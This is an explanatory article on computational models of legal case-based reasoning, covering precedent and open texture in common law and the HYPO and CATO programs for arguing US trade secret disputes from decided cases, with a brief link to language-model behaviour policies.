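# Computational models of legal case-based reasoning, from HYPO and CATO to the alignment of language models

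## How courts argue from earlier cases

Computational models of legal case-based reasoning are programs and formal logics for arguing about a legal dispute by comparing it with disputes that courts have already decided. Researchers in the field of AI and law have built them since the 1980s. Most of the models imitate how lawyers argue in the common law, the legal tradition of England, the United States and other countries, where court decisions are part of the law. Contract, trusts and tort (civil wrongs such as negligence) developed there largely without statutes. A lawyer in one of those areas often has to show that an earlier case is similar enough to the client's case, or different enough from it, and researchers use the models to try to define exactly what that involves.

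### Precedent and what binds

A precedent is a decided case that someone cites as a reason for deciding a new one, the current case, the same way. A decision creates a precedent only if the parties disagreed about the law and the court had to settle the disagreement. Most lawsuits are about who did what to whom, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precedent and Analogy in Legal Reasoning* points out that these create no precedent. Later courts must stand by a precedent, a doctrine called stare decisis (Latin for standing by things decided). Lower courts have to follow the courts above them. Appeal courts mostly follow their own past decisions too, but in some circumstances they may overrule one, which ends its binding force.

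A common-law court must follow a binding precedent even if it believes the earlier court got the law wrong, whereas a person who doubts an old decision of their own will usually think it through again. One reason for the rule is consistency, since two people in the same legal position ought to receive the same treatment. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy accepts consistency as a reason to treat past decisions as a source of law, but not as a reason to repeat mistakes. Defenders of strict precedent therefore also appeal to other reasons, such as the expectations that people form from an earlier ruling.

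The binding part of a decision is its ratio decidendi, or ratio, which consists of the ruling on the disputed point of law and the facts that the court treated as crucial to it. The judges' other remarks, called obiter dicta, are not binding. For example, suppose a trustee, who holds property for someone else's benefit, wrongly gives that property away, and the beneficiary sues the recipient to get it back. The beneficiary can argue that the recipient received trust property, received it in breach of trust, and paid nothing. The recipient can argue that the trustee had legal title and the power to transfer it, and that the recipient knew nothing of the breach. If the court finds for the beneficiary, the ratio is that anyone who receives trust property in breach of trust, without paying for it, must give it back.

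Judges seldom write the ratio like a line from a statute. They write long, discursive opinions and rarely label the ratio, and even when they do formulate one, their exact wording does not bind later courts. A later court therefore has to decide how abstractly to read the facts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the difficulty with a case in which a woman fell ill after drinking ginger beer from an opaque bottle that contained a decomposing snail. The manufacturer was held responsible although she had no contract with the company. The bottle of ginger beer was a beverage, but also a consumable, an article for human use, and a thing capable of causing injury if negligently produced, and each of these descriptions makes the precedent apply more widely than the one before.

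### Distinguishing, exceptions and stronger cases

Suppose a second recipient also pays nothing for trust property, but has since used it as security for a loan. The ratio covers her, but the court may distinguish the precedent, which means declining to follow it because of a difference between the two cases. It might rule that a recipient who has relied on the gift to her own disadvantage can keep the property. The new ruling must keep every element of the old ratio, add at least one more, and be compatible with the result of the precedent. The court could not excuse the second recipient merely because she acted in good faith, since the first recipient also acted in good faith and lost.

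Courts with no power to overrule a decision can still distinguish it. The English Court of Appeal, for instance, must accept the rulings of the country's highest court, but it may decline to apply one to a case that differs materially. Legal theorists have asked how a higher court's rule can bind a lower court that may narrow it whenever it finds a suitable difference. Some reply that precedents do lay down rules, which later courts may amend within limits. Others say that later courts are bound by the principles that justify a decision. Grant Lamond has defended another view, that a precedent records that certain reasons outweighed others in one set of circumstances, and later courts must treat that weighing as correct. Logicians have since formalized this view.

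After the second case, the law of trusts contains what logicians call a defeasible rule, one whose conclusion holds unless a stronger rule or an exception defeats it. Recipients who paid nothing must return the property unless they have relied on having it. Learning that the recipient took out a loan can undo the beneficiary's claim, whereas no further fact about a triangle can undo a valid proof that its angles sum to 180 degrees. Any program that reasons with legal rules therefore needs a way to withdraw a conclusion when it receives new facts.

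A third recipient paid nothing, did not rely on the gift, and knew all along that the trustee was breaking the trust. Every fact that helped the beneficiary in the precedent is present here too, and this recipient lacks the earlier one's best defence, innocence. If the beneficiary could recover from an innocent recipient, the case for recovering from a guilty one is even stronger. Lawyers call this an a fortiori argument, meaning that the current case is at least as strong for one side as a precedent that side won. The opponent has no relevant difference to point to, so this is the easiest kind of argument from precedent to justify, and also the easiest to compute. But it requires knowing which side each fact favours. A lawyer who doesn't know whether a family tie between trustee and recipient helps or hurts the recipient cannot tell whether a case with such a tie is stronger than one without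 it.

Sometimes the current case falls outside the ratio of the earlier one. A lawyer can then argue by analogy that the reasons for the earlier decision also apply to the new facts. For example, the reasons for a decision about a trustee who gave away trust property might also apply to a company director who gave away the company's property. The court may find the analogy persuasive, but it has no duty to follow or distinguish a case whose ratio does not cover the facts.

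### Open texture

The standard argument that legislators cannot avoid all this by writing clear general rules in advance comes from a 1958 debate between the legal philosophers H.L.A. Hart and Lon Fuller. *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park* (Schauer, 2008) reconstructs the debate in detail. Hart imagined a rule that forbids anyone to take a vehicle into a public park. The rule plainly excludes an ordinary car, but Hart asked whether it also excludes bicycles, roller skates, toy automobiles and airplanes, in a passage reproduced on Harvard University's *legal theory* page. On his account, general words have a core of settled meaning, surrounded by a penumbra of debatable cases that neither the dictionary nor the rule decides. Hart was answering the legal realists, some of whom thought legal rules settled very little. He thought they had spent too long looking at hard appeals, which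 come from the penumbra, and had mistaken them for the whole of the law.

Hart called this feature of general terms open texture, an idea that Zeifert, in *Rethinking Hart*, traces to the philosophers Friedrich Waismann and Ludwig Wittgenstein. Open texture affects both statutes and precedents. In *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law* (1961), Hart argued that guiding people by example and guiding them by general language differ much less than they seem to, because someone still has to recognise a particular situation as an instance of the general words.

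Fuller objected with the example of a group of patriots who want to mount a military truck, in perfect working order, on a pedestal in the park as a war memorial. A truck is clearly a vehicle in everyday speech, but Fuller doubted that the rule excluded this one. He concluded that nobody can tell whether a rule applies without knowing what the rule is for. He was attacking the idea of a core and, as Schauer observes, had little quarrel with the idea of a penumbra.

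The bicycle and the truck raise separate questions that are easy to confuse. *On the Open Texture of Law* (Schauer, 2011) argues that open texture does not make legal rules defeasible, though Hart himself seems to have thought it did. A park official may be quite unsure whether roller skates count as vehicles, even in a legal system that allows no exceptions to its rules. Another official may be certain that the truck is a vehicle and still have authority to exempt it. Anyone building a model therefore has to treat separately whether a term covers the facts and, if it does, whether something overrides the rule.

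### A scaffold, a coffee urn and a car

Courts often treat cases as similar even when they do not look alike. The stock example in AI and law is a line of New York decisions about dangerous objects. For a long time, people injured by a defective product could not sue its maker for negligence unless they had bought it directly from the maker. Lawyers call this restriction privity, and *One Step Forward Two Steps Back* (2026) covers its decline in New York. The New York courts had made an exception for a seller who mislabeled a poison, and the question was how far that exception went.

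Donald MacPherson was thrown from his Buick when a wheel crumbled. He had bought the car from a dealer. Buick had bought the wheel from another company and had not inspected it, although a reasonable inspection could have revealed the bad wood. Buick argued that the poison exception covered only things whose normal function is to injure or destroy, such as explosives and weapons. In *MacPherson v Buick Motor Co*, Judge Cardozo (1916), writing for the state's highest court, answered with later cases. The court had applied the exception to a contractor whose scaffold injured a painter's workmen, and to the manufacturer of a large coffee urn that exploded in a restaurant, although an urn's normal function is not to injure or destroy. Cardozo treated bottles of aerated water the same way as the urn. He also cited a lower court's decision that applied the exception to an elevator, but left open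 whether that decision was right.

*HYPO'S Legacy*, Bench-Capon's survey of thirty years of research, says that these things and the car were all dangerous, but not visibly so. Cardozo's test was more precise. He asked whether a thing was "reasonably certain to place life and limb in peril when negligently made", and added that the nature of such a thing gives warning of the danger. The hidden element is the defect, which a user who makes no tests will not discover. The maker also had to know that people other than the buyer would use the thing without new tests. Buick knew all this. It had designed the car to reach fifty miles an hour, given it three seats, and sold it to a dealer who meant to resell it.

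Two other cases in the opinion look much more like MacPherson's. In one, a small balance wheel on a circular saw broke. In the other, an English case, a mail coach broke down because of latent defects. A search for shared words or physical resemblance might well rank these cases first, but the defendant won both. Cardozo distinguished them. The maker of the balance wheel had pointed out the flaw to a buyer who wanted something cheap, and the wheel then lasted five years, so the danger was hardly imminent. In the coach case, the defendant had not manufactured the vehicle. Cardozo also remarked that precedents from the days of the stage coach did not fit modern travel.

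Judges disagreed about this. Chief Judge Willard Bartlett dissented, objecting that the ruling extended liability further than any earlier decision of the court, and a federal court had already refused to extend the poison exception to cars. Schauer and Spellman (2017), in *Analogy, Expertise, and Experience*, argue that analogy begins with a perception of similarity that draws on the perceiver's knowledge and training. The disagreement in New York fits that account, but it also shows that people with legal training can still disagree. A program has no such background unless someone supplies it. HYPO, the first influential system of its kind, compared cases on legally relevant aspects instead of raw facts. Bench-Capon explains that this was because cases that courts hold to be similar can have very different facts, and everyday notions of similarity are not enough to identify them.

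### Trade secrets, and the programs that argue about them

HYPO worked in US trade secret law, and so did most of its successors. The National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws' *Uniform Trade Secrets Act* (1985) sets out the main elements of a claim. According to *What Is a Trade Secret?*, 48 states and the District of Columbia have adopted this model statute in some form. The federal version, in the United States Code's *Definitions* (2021), closely resembles it. The plaintiff's information must have economic value because competitors do not know it and cannot readily find it out by proper means. The plaintiff must also have made reasonable efforts to keep it secret, for example by restricting access to employees who need it. Finally, the defendant must have obtained the information by improper means, such as theft, bribery or deception, or have disclosed or used it in breach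 of a duty of confidence. A defendant who invented the same thing independently, or bought the product on the open market and took it apart to see how it worked, has done nothing wrong. Much depends on how courts interpret words like "reasonable" and "improper". According to the official commentary on the model statute, a complete list of improper means is impossible. One court counted aerial reconnaissance of a half-built factory as improper, although flying over a factory is otherwise lawful.

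Edwina Rissland and Kevin Ashley presented HYPO in 1987 at the first International Conference on AI and Law. According to *A history of AI and Law in 50 papers* (Bench-Capon, Araszkiewicz and colleagues, 2012), a panel there treated rule-based and case-based systems as competitors, a rivalry that later faded. In the 1990s, Ashley and Vincent Aleven built CATO around factors, which are fact patterns that are either present or absent in a case. Ashley later worked with Stefanie Brüninghaus on predicting outcomes issue by issue. Henry Prakken and Giovanni Sartor showed how to rewrite a set of precedents as rules with priorities between them, which led to formal logics of precedent. Other researchers explained the priorities by the purposes and values that the law serves, and in the 2010s several returned to matters of degree, which factors had left out. More recently, researchers have given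 the same factors and precedents to language models, which learn from very large amounts of text to produce text.

The developers of those language models face Hart's problem too. A behaviour policy, a developer's written statement of how its model should act, relies on general words, and users keep making requests that its writers did not foresee. Decided examples can help to settle what the words mean, but only if someone can say which example a new request resembles and which differences matter.

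## HYPO: comparing cases on dimensions

HYPO is a program that takes a description of a trade secret dispute and prints an outline of what each side could argue from earlier cases. *Modelling Legal Argument* (Ashley, 1988), a doctoral dissertation supervised by Edwina Rissland at the University of Massachusetts, gives the most detailed account of it. The program identifies the legally relevant aspects of the new dispute, retrieves the precedents that share some of them, orders those precedents, and builds arguments from them.

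HYPO compares cases on their relevant aspects, called dimensions. Each dimension has a range of values, from most favourable to one side to most favourable to the other. Ashley's version had 13 dimensions, 12 for trade secrets and one for contracts. Its case base contained 33 cases, two of them made up.

### From facts to dimensions

In the 1950s the company USM spent five years developing a machine that makes blind rivets, fasteners that a worker can insert from one side only. A competitor, Marson, later hired a USM employee to build a similar machine from USM's blueprints, and USM sued. USM had made its employees sign nondisclosure agreements and kept the public out of its production areas. But it had not marked the blueprints as confidential or told employees that the blueprints were secret, and it had let distributors, including the defendants, tour the plant with an escort. In *USM Corp.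 v. Marson Fastener Corp.* (1979), a Massachusetts court had to decide whether USM had done enough to protect its secret.

Ashley gave HYPO this case as if nobody had decided it yet. The user describes a case by filling in forms, with entries for each company, product, employee, agreement and disclosure. The program then checks the conditions for each of its dimensions. For the security-measures dimension to apply, two companies must make competing products, the plaintiff must have information about its own product, and the form must list what the plaintiff did to protect that information. That dimension applied to this case, and so did competitive advantage, which measures how much development time or money the defendant saved through access to the plaintiff's information. USM had needed 60 months to develop its machine, and Marson only 36.

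HYPO also records near misses, which are dimensions that would apply if the case had one more crucial fact. For instance, the forms for USM contain nothing about disclosures to outsiders, but if USM had made any, precedents about disclosure would be relevant. HYPO's analysis depends heavily on what the user enters. The forms list no employees for either company, although Marson had hired one of USM's, so no dimension about employees who change jobs could apply.

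HYPO's dimensions take different kinds of values. The number of outsiders to whom the plaintiff disclosed the secret is a graded dimension that runs from zero to ten million, and the plaintiff's claim weakens as the number rises. A related dimension records the percentage of those outsiders who had to keep the information confidential. In principle it runs from 0 to 100, but Bench-Capon points out that the system recognises only the two ends, so in effect it is binary. The bribery dimension applies only if the defendant paid the plaintiff's employee to change jobs, which weakens the defendant's case. A defendant who paid nobody gains no advantage from that. The dimension for security measures has eight possible entries, such as restricting visitors or marking products confidential. One plaintiff ranks above another on this dimension if it took every measure the other took and at least one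 more.

Legal theorists had complained that accounts of analogy don't explain which similarities matter. One of them, Steven Burton, called judging this a "mysterious activity". HYPO addresses the problem by considering only features that courts have already treated as important. For each dimension, the case base holds at least one decision that a court reached because of or despite the feature, and a lawyer can cite that decision to show that the feature matters.

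Ashley considered appealing to general legal principles instead, but the party who would lose under a principle will dispute what it means and whether it applies. The other side must then cite cases in which courts applied it, and again explain why those cases are similar. Ashley avoided this regress by starting from plain facts that lawyers accept as relevant without further citation. Most of the dimensions came from the footnotes of legal treatises and articles, where experts had already grouped cases that share a feature. But HYPO cannot use a fact that no dimension covers, however important a judge might find it.

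### The claims lattice

HYPO orders precedents by how on point they are, meaning how closely they match the current case. Write D(x) for the set of dimensions that apply to a case x, and let c be the current case. A precedent p is more on point than a precedent q if and only if

D(q) ∩ D(c) ⊊ D(p) ∩ D(c).

In words, p must share with the current case every dimension that q shares with it, and at least one more. The program arranges the precedents in a graph called a claims lattice, with the current case at the root and the less on-point precedents further away. For USM, the lattice has three groups:

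| Dimensions shared with USM | Precedents the plaintiff won | Precedents the defendant won |
|---|---|---|
| Security measures and competitive advantage | Space Aero | none |
| Security measures only | Eastern Marble, Plant Industries, Peggy Lawton Kitchens | Healy, Amoco |
| Competitive advantage only | Telex, Kewanee, Analogic, Schulenburg, Widget-King (made up) | Pressure Science |

Space Aero is more on point than the other eleven. But HYPO cannot rank Eastern Marble against Telex, because each shares a dimension with USM that the other does not. HYPO also does not rank precedents by the number of dimensions they share with the current case. In another of Ashley's examples, it treated two precedents as equally on point although one shared three dimensions with the current case and the other shared two, because the two were not a subset of the three. Most case-based programs of the time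 resolved such conflicts with a fixed ranking of features. Ashley rejected this because a feature that usually matters more than another may matter less when the other facts differ.

The lattice does not account for degree, so Healy, where the plaintiff had taken only minimal precautions, sits beside Eastern Marble, where the precautions were adequate. It also leaves out dimensions that a precedent has and the current case lacks. In Space Aero, the defendant had bribed one of the plaintiff's employees, who brought along information about the product. HYPO's description of USM contains nothing like that, so USM's claim is weaker in this respect. The most on-point precedent therefore need not support an a fortiori argument, and the opponent may still be able to distinguish it.

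### An argument in three plies

HYPO's arguments have up to three steps, or plies. First, one side cites a precedent that it wants the court to follow. The other side responds by distinguishing that precedent and citing counter-examples, which are precedents with the opposite outcome. The first side then rebuts, mainly by distinguishing the counter-examples. Bench-Capon compares this to oral argument in the US Supreme Court, except that HYPO prints the whole argument without interruptions for judges' questions.

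A precedent is suitable for the first ply only if the side citing it won and at least one shared dimension favours that side. Pressure Science does not meet the second condition. The defendant won that case despite gaining a head start from the plaintiff's information. A head start tends to suggest that the defendant misused a secret, so Marson would gain little by opening with the case. But if USM argues that Marson should lose because of its head start, Pressure Science is a good reply.

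HYPO cites Space Aero for USM, a case where the plaintiff took security measures, the defendant saved time or expense, and the plaintiff won. It responds for Marson that Space Aero also involved a bribe and an employee who brought information to the defendant. It finds no counter-example to rebut, so the third ply is empty.

The argument from Eastern Marble uses all three plies:

1. USM cites Eastern Marble, where the plaintiff took security measures and won.
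2. Marson replies that the parties in Eastern Marble had a nondisclosure agreement with each other, and cites Healy, which the defendant won.
3. USM answers that it took more security measures than the plaintiff in Healy, and that Marson saved more time or expense than the defendant there.

If Marson opens with Healy, HYPO can also cite Space Aero against it. Space Aero shares both of USM's dimensions and Healy shares only one, so Space Aero trumps Healy.

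Bench-Capon gives Marson a stronger reply to Space Aero in a version of the example that assumes USM did disclose its secrets to outsiders and uses an extended lattice, in which near misses count as shared dimensions. Marson can then object that the plaintiff in Space Aero had made no such disclosures. It can also cite two counter-examples, Automated Systems and Crown Industries, in which the plaintiffs lost. Crown had told seven outsiders about its product and had also made disclosures to the defendant in negotiations. Automated Systems had disclosed information in negotiations too, and its information was about customers' business operations, which courts protect less readily than technical knowledge. In the extended lattice, Space Aero shares three dimensions with USM and each counter-example shares two. Neither counter-example's two dimensions are both among Space Aero's three, so all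 the precedents count as equally on point.

HYPO's output does not use the two cases like this, because the disclosures were not among the facts Ashley had entered. It mentions the cases only in its proposed changes to the facts, suggesting that Marson's position would be stronger if USM had disclosed information as Crown or Automated Systems did. In Bench-Capon's version, USM could respond in the third ply by distinguishing both counter-examples, since neither the security-measures dimension nor the competitive-advantage dimension applies to them. It could also emphasise that its own case is strong on both dimensions, and show that disclosure does not always defeat a claim, because the plaintiff in Space Aero had also disclosed information to the defendant in negotiations and won.

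The real court ruled for USM, holding that the owner of a trade secret need not take "heroic measures" to protect it. It cited Space Aero and Eastern Marble with approval and distinguished Healy because the precautions in that case were poor, as HYPO had done. This is encouraging but limited evidence that HYPO's arguments resemble those of lawyers. The court also discussed 31 cases that were not in HYPO's case base. Ashley made the comparison himself, for only a handful of disputes, and had not yet run a planned blind test against lawyers and law students.

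### Trading privacy against urgency

Cases spread over 13 dimensions are hard to picture, so Bench-Capon explains the idea with a two-dimensional example. The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution protects people from unreasonable searches, so the police usually need a warrant to search. They may search a car without one if they have probable cause and the search is urgent enough, for example because they might lose the evidence while they wait. Each decided case is a point on a chart with urgency on the horizontal axis and the expectation of privacy on the vertical axis.

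Searches of things that cannot move are towards the left of the chart, and the police must get a warrant for these because they have time to. Emergencies, such as an immediate threat to the President's life, are towards the right, and the police need no warrant for them. Something in plain view in a public place is near the bottom, because nobody can expect much privacy there. An intimate body search is near the top and requires a warrant.

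The middle of the chart is a region of trade-off, where neither consideration decides the matter alone. A search that intrudes more on privacy may still be lawful if it is also more urgent, so the boundary between lawful and unlawful searches slopes across this region. Bench-Capon draws it at 45 degrees, which represents an even exchange between privacy and urgency, but it could also be a curve. In the top right corner, where both considerations are strongest, a court may have to decide which takes priority, perhaps by asking which value matters more.

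HYPO uses precedents to argue about which side of the boundary the current case is on, without drawing the boundary itself. Suppose a court has allowed a search without a warrant. If a new search is more urgent and intrudes less on privacy, the police have an a fortiori argument. If it is more urgent but also intrudes more, both sides have an argument.

Bench-Capon gives two reasons why HYPO's creators modelled argument instead of using statistics to find a boundary between two groups of points. The first is that the aim of the project was to reason as lawyers do, and people do not reason about cases by fitting lines. The second is that there were far too few cases. HYPO had 33, many of which used only some of the dimensions, typically no more than four or five. Fitting a boundary would have taken hundreds or thousands, and analysing them all would have been far too much work for a doctoral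 project in the 1980s. The first reason would not matter to someone who only wanted to predict outcomes. But Ashley and Rissland, in *Compare and Contrast, A Test of Expertise*, thought that in reasoning from cases there "seldom is one right answer", and they wanted the program to present the competing arguments rather than make predictions.

### Hypothetical cases

HYPO is named after hypotheticals, the invented cases that judges and law professors use to test a position. Ashley gives an example from the Supreme Court's hearing in *Sony Corp. v. Universal City Studios* (1984). The studios' lawyer argued that Sony was responsible if it sold video recorders knowing that customers would copy protected programmes. A Justice asked whether it would matter if people were free to copy about ten per cent of all programmes, and the lawyer said that was too small a share. Asked about 50 per cent, the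 lawyer replied that Sony would be responsible even if only one programme were protected. The lawyer also conceded that Xerox would be responsible for its photocopiers if it knew of illegal copying, which the Justice called "a rather extreme position". Ashley analyses the exchange as a series of moves along one dimension, the share of programmes that anyone may copy.

Before HYPO, Rissland had studied how people use examples in mathematics. According to Rissland, Ashley and Branting (2006), in *Case-based reasoning and law*, this work led to a method that retrieves a good example and modifies it to meet further requirements. HYPO does much the same with legal cases. Rissland and Ashley, in *Hypotheticals as Heuristic Device*, list five ways the program can modify a case. It can make the case stronger or weaker on a dimension that already applies, or push it to the extreme. It can supply the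 missing fact for a near miss, or add a related dimension, often one that favours the other side. It can also take a case that one side won and move it towards a case that side lost, which creates a near win.

Ashley and Rissland show how this changes an argument, using a dispute between Crown and a competitor, Kawneer, over a power unit for automatic doors. Kawneer cites the Midland-Ross case, whose plaintiff had disclosed its secret to outsiders and lost. Crown replies that it told only seven outsiders, whereas the plaintiff in Midland-Ross told 100. It adds that the plaintiff in another case, Data General, told 6,000 and still won. Kawneer answers that those 6,000 had agreed to keep the information secret.

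HYPO next changes the facts so that Crown's seven outsiders had also agreed to secrecy. Data General now shares two dimensions with the current case, and Midland-Ross shares only one of them, so Data General is more on point and trumps Midland-Ross. Crown's lawyer should therefore find out what the seven outsiders had promised.

HYPO can also generate hypotheticals in which Crown told 10,000 people, or ten million. It can vary the number but cannot reason about why the number matters. As Ashley acknowledges, it cannot infer that something 10,000 people know is hardly a secret, even if all of them have promised not to tell.

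Bench-Capon (2023), in *Whatever Happened to Hypotheticals?*, takes HYPO's name as a sign of how important its creators thought hypotheticals were. But Bench-Capon's earlier survey observes that even the finished HYPO used them less than one might have hoped. Later systems mostly concentrated on other things. One likely reason is the switch from dimensions to factors, which are either present or absent. A program can add or remove a factor, but it cannot move a case gradually along one to find the point where the answer changes. Whoever describes the case has already decided, for example, whether the plaintiff told enough outsiders for the disclosure to count against it. The later systems also had different purposes. CATO, for instance, taught students to distinguish cases, which they could practise without asking where a threshold lies.

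### Stronger arguments without a verdict

HYPO reports which side has the stronger argument, but it does not pick a winner. Ashley wrote that its criteria are not strong enough for that, and that probably no criteria are, although later researchers used similar comparisons to predict outcomes. A side has a strong argument if it can cite at least one precedent that the other side cannot trump with a more on-point counter-example. If only one side can do this, as in USM, its argument is the stronger. If both can, HYPO reports that both arguments are strong.

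The side whose argument HYPO rates as stronger may still lose in court. Lindley, an analyst at the oil company Amoco, worked outside office hours to develop a computer system for analysing data from oil wells. Amoco had a nondisclosure agreement with Lindley and went to court to stop Lindley from using or disclosing information about the system. HYPO rated Amoco's argument as the stronger. One of Amoco's best precedents was Structural Dynamics, in which employees had developed a product themselves but had agreed to keep it confidential. HYPO could also produce the obvious reply, that the agreement in Structural Dynamics covered the product specifically and Amoco's did not. But HYPO rates each side's argument by which precedents trump which, so a distinction like this did not change its assessment. The court gave the distinction much more weight and lifted the order against Lindley.

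## CATO: factors, and how much a difference matters

HYPO could point out a distinction between two cases, but it could not generate arguments about how much it mattered. CATO (Case Argument TutOrial), a later program for teaching law students, could generate arguments that a distinction was important or that it was not. Aleven and Ashley developed CATO at the University of Pittsburgh, where Ashley had joined a research centre on learning.

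Law professors had noticed that beginners often misunderstand what a distinction is. Desai and Ashley (2002), in *Teaching with Dialectic Arguments vs. Didactic Explanations*, report that students can find factual differences between two cases but may not realise that only some of these help their argument. Some even cite differences that help the other side. CATO was meant to teach students which differences they can use, which ones an opponent can explain away, and how.

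### Cases as sets of factors

A factor in CATO is a stereotypical pattern of facts that always favours the same side. A human analyst reads each case and decides which factors are present, whereas HYPO worked out from the facts which dimensions applied. CATO reasons only with the analyst's list of factors, although students can also read a short summary of the facts.

CATO has 26 factors, numbered F1 to F27 with no F9, and its case base contains 148 cases. Zhang and Ashley (2026), in *Where Do Legal Factors Live in LLMs?*, give the full catalogue. Eight of the factors are:

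| Factor | Favours | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| F1 Disclosure in negotiations | Defendant | The plaintiff disclosed its information to the defendant in negotiations |
| F4 Agreed not to disclose | Plaintiff | The defendant signed a nondisclosure agreement with the plaintiff |
| F6 Security measures | Plaintiff | The plaintiff took concrete steps to protect the information |
| F15 Unique product | Plaintiff | The plaintiff was the only manufacturer of the product |
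| F16 Reverse-engineerable | Defendant | Someone could learn the information by examining the product |
| F18 Identical products | Plaintiff | The defendant's product was identical to the plaintiff's |
| F21 Knew information was confidential | Plaintiff | The defendant knew that the information was confidential |
| F23 Waiver of confidentiality | Defendant | The plaintiff gave up confidentiality by agreement |

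Many of CATO's factors correspond to points or ranges on HYPO's dimensions. For example, CATO replaces HYPO's single dimension for security measures with two factors, F6 for a plaintiff who took such measures and F19 for one who took none. CATO also has factors for matters that HYPO's dimensions did not cover, mostly about how the defendant obtained the information. Some of them are easy to confuse, such as F16, which means the defendant could have learned the secret by taking the product apart, and F25, which means the defendant did so.

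### Which differences count

Desai and Ashley use a dispute over a cocktail to show how CATO compares cases. Tony Mason invented a drink called Lynchburg Lemonade, which only his tavern served (F15), and took some steps to protect the recipe (F6). He disclosed it in negotiations with a sales agent for the Jack Daniel's distillery (F1), who knew it was a "secret formula" (F21). The distillery then marketed an identical cocktail without paying him (F18). But anyone could have worked out the recipe from the drink itself (F16).

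Mason's side cites a case that the aircraft maker Boeing won as plaintiff. Like Mason, Boeing had taken security measures and had disclosed its information in negotiations with a defendant who knew it was confidential. That defendant had signed a nondisclosure agreement (F4) and used materials under confidentiality restrictions (F14). Boeing had also disclosed information to outsiders (F10), but under restrictions (F12).

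Each of CATO's 26 factors now falls into one of seven groups, depending on which case it appears in and which side it favours:

| Group | Factors | Mason's position compared with Boeing's |
|---|---|---|
| Pro-plaintiff, in both cases | F6, F21 | The same |
| Pro-defendant, in both cases | F1 | The same |
| Pro-plaintiff, only in the current case | F15, F18 | Stronger |
| Pro-defendant, only in the current case | F16 | Weaker |
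| Pro-plaintiff, only in the precedent | F4, F12, F14 | Weaker |
| Pro-defendant, only in the precedent | F10 | Stronger |
| In neither case | The other 16 | Not relevant |

Mason cites Boeing because of the factors the two cases share, and a precedent needs at least one shared factor to be worth citing. Even F1, which favours the distillery, helps him, because Boeing won despite making the same kind of disclosure.

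The distillery's lawyer wants to show that Mason's claim is weaker than Boeing's was. There are only two ways in which it can be weaker. Mason may lack something that helped Boeing, or he may have a problem that Boeing did not have. Let P(x) be the set of pro-plaintiff factors in a case x, and Q(x) the set of pro-defendant factors. If the plaintiff cites a precedent p in a current case c, the defendant's distinctions are

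(P(p) \ P(c)) ∪ (Q(c) \ Q(p)),

where A \ B means everything in A that is not in B. For the cocktail this gives F4, F12, F14 and F16. If the set is empty, the plaintiff has an a fortiori argument.

In one exercise, a student playing the distillery's lawyer distinguishes Boeing by citing F15, F16 and F18. F16 is a good choice, but F15 and F18 are strengths of Mason's that Boeing lacked, so citing them in effect argues the opponent's case. CATO replies for Mason that these two factors justify a decision for the plaintiff "even more strongly" than in Boeing.

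If the defendant cites a precedent that a defendant won, the plaintiff can use pro-defendant factors that appear only in the precedent and pro-plaintiff factors that appear only in the current case to distinguish the precedent.

This test looks at one factor at a time, so it can produce distinctions that matter little. For example, it counts against Mason that he, unlike Boeing, did not restrict outsiders who learned the secret. But the factors listed for his case include no disclosure to outsiders, so he had nobody to restrict. A good lawyer would point this out at once, and a program needs some information about why each factor matters to do the same.

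### The factor hierarchy

An early version of CATO had no such information, and its students had to supply their own. In *Using a Well-Structured Model to Teach in an Ill-Structured Domain*, Aleven and Ashley (1995) describe students who were arguing for the defendant in a dispute called Motorola. They wanted to cite Eaton, a case that its defendant had won and that shared five factors with Motorola. The plaintiff could distinguish Eaton in two ways. The information could be learned by reverse engineering (F16) only in Eaton, and the defendant had bribed the plaintiff's employees to change jobs (F2) only in Motorola.

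The students rejected both distinctions. They argued that competitors already knew the information in both cases (F20), so it hardly mattered that reverse engineering was also possible in one of them. They also argued that the "substantial salaries and bonuses" in the case summary, which had been treated as a bribe (F2), might just be ordinary pay for skilled workers. In the first argument, they related two factors to a common concern, whether the information was already available to others. In the second, they went back to the facts and questioned whether F2 applied at all.

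CATO's factor hierarchy supplies background knowledge for arguments of the first kind but does not help with the second, because the program has no access to the facts behind a factor. *Reasoning Symbolically About Partially Matched Cases* (Ashley and Aleven, 1997) explains that the hierarchy captures the significance of similarities and differences between cases, given the purposes of the legal categories.

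The 26 factors are at the bottom of the hierarchy. Abstract factors above them represent more general concerns, such as whether the plaintiff made efforts to maintain secrecy, or whether the information was known or available elsewhere. At the top are legal issues, such as whether the information is a trade secret. Each of CATO's five issues has its own hierarchy, but a factor can appear in more than one.

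The links between levels are reasons for or against a conclusion, unlike the links in a biological classification, which mean "is a kind of". For example, a waiver of confidentiality is linked to efforts to maintain secrecy because it is a reason to conclude that the plaintiff made none. A supporting link does not guarantee its conclusion, since a plaintiff may have taken some security measures and still not have made a real effort to keep the secret.

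A case can contain reasons on both sides, so CATO needs a way to handle conflicts. Roth (2003), in *Case-based reasoning in the law*, explains that each link is either weak or strong, and that strong support for one conclusion blocks weak support for the opposite one. For example, security measures weakly support the conclusion that the plaintiff made efforts to maintain secrecy, while a waiver strongly supports the opposite conclusion. If both are present, CATO no longer treats the security measures as evidence of such efforts. A waiver (F23) likewise cancels the support that a nondisclosure agreement (F4) gives to the conclusion that the parties had an express confidentiality agreement.

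Other conflicts have no general solution. If a defendant reverse-engineered the product (F25) but also deceived the plaintiff (F26), whether the defendant used questionable means may depend on details that the factors leave out. One of the students in the 1995 study discovered how hard it is to find a general rule. He reasoned that security measures serve only to keep information secret, so they become irrelevant once the plaintiff has disclosed the secret to outsiders or competitors know it. He predicted that the defendant had won every case with these factors, but when he searched CATO's case base, he was surprised to find that the plaintiff had won some of them.

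### Downplaying and emphasising

Roth works through several examples based on Aleven's 1997 doctoral dissertation. In each, the plaintiff cites a precedent in which the plaintiff had taken security measures (F6) and the court found that the information was a trade secret. The current case lacks F6, so the defendant distinguishes the precedent on that ground.

Suppose the defendant in the current case had signed a nondisclosure agreement (F4). The plaintiff can then downplay the distinction. CATO follows the link from F6 up to efforts to maintain secrecy, then searches the current case for another factor that supports the same conclusion. It finds F4, so the plaintiff can argue that both plaintiffs tried to keep their information secret, one with security measures and the other with an agreement. Security measures were relevant in the first place because they bear on this more abstract concern.

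A distinction can also matter less because of another factor in the precedent. Suppose the plaintiff in the precedent had taken security measures but had also waived confidentiality (F23). The waiver is a reason to conclude that this plaintiff made no serious effort at secrecy, yet the plaintiff won. The current plaintiff can then argue that the precedent was no stronger than the current case on this point.

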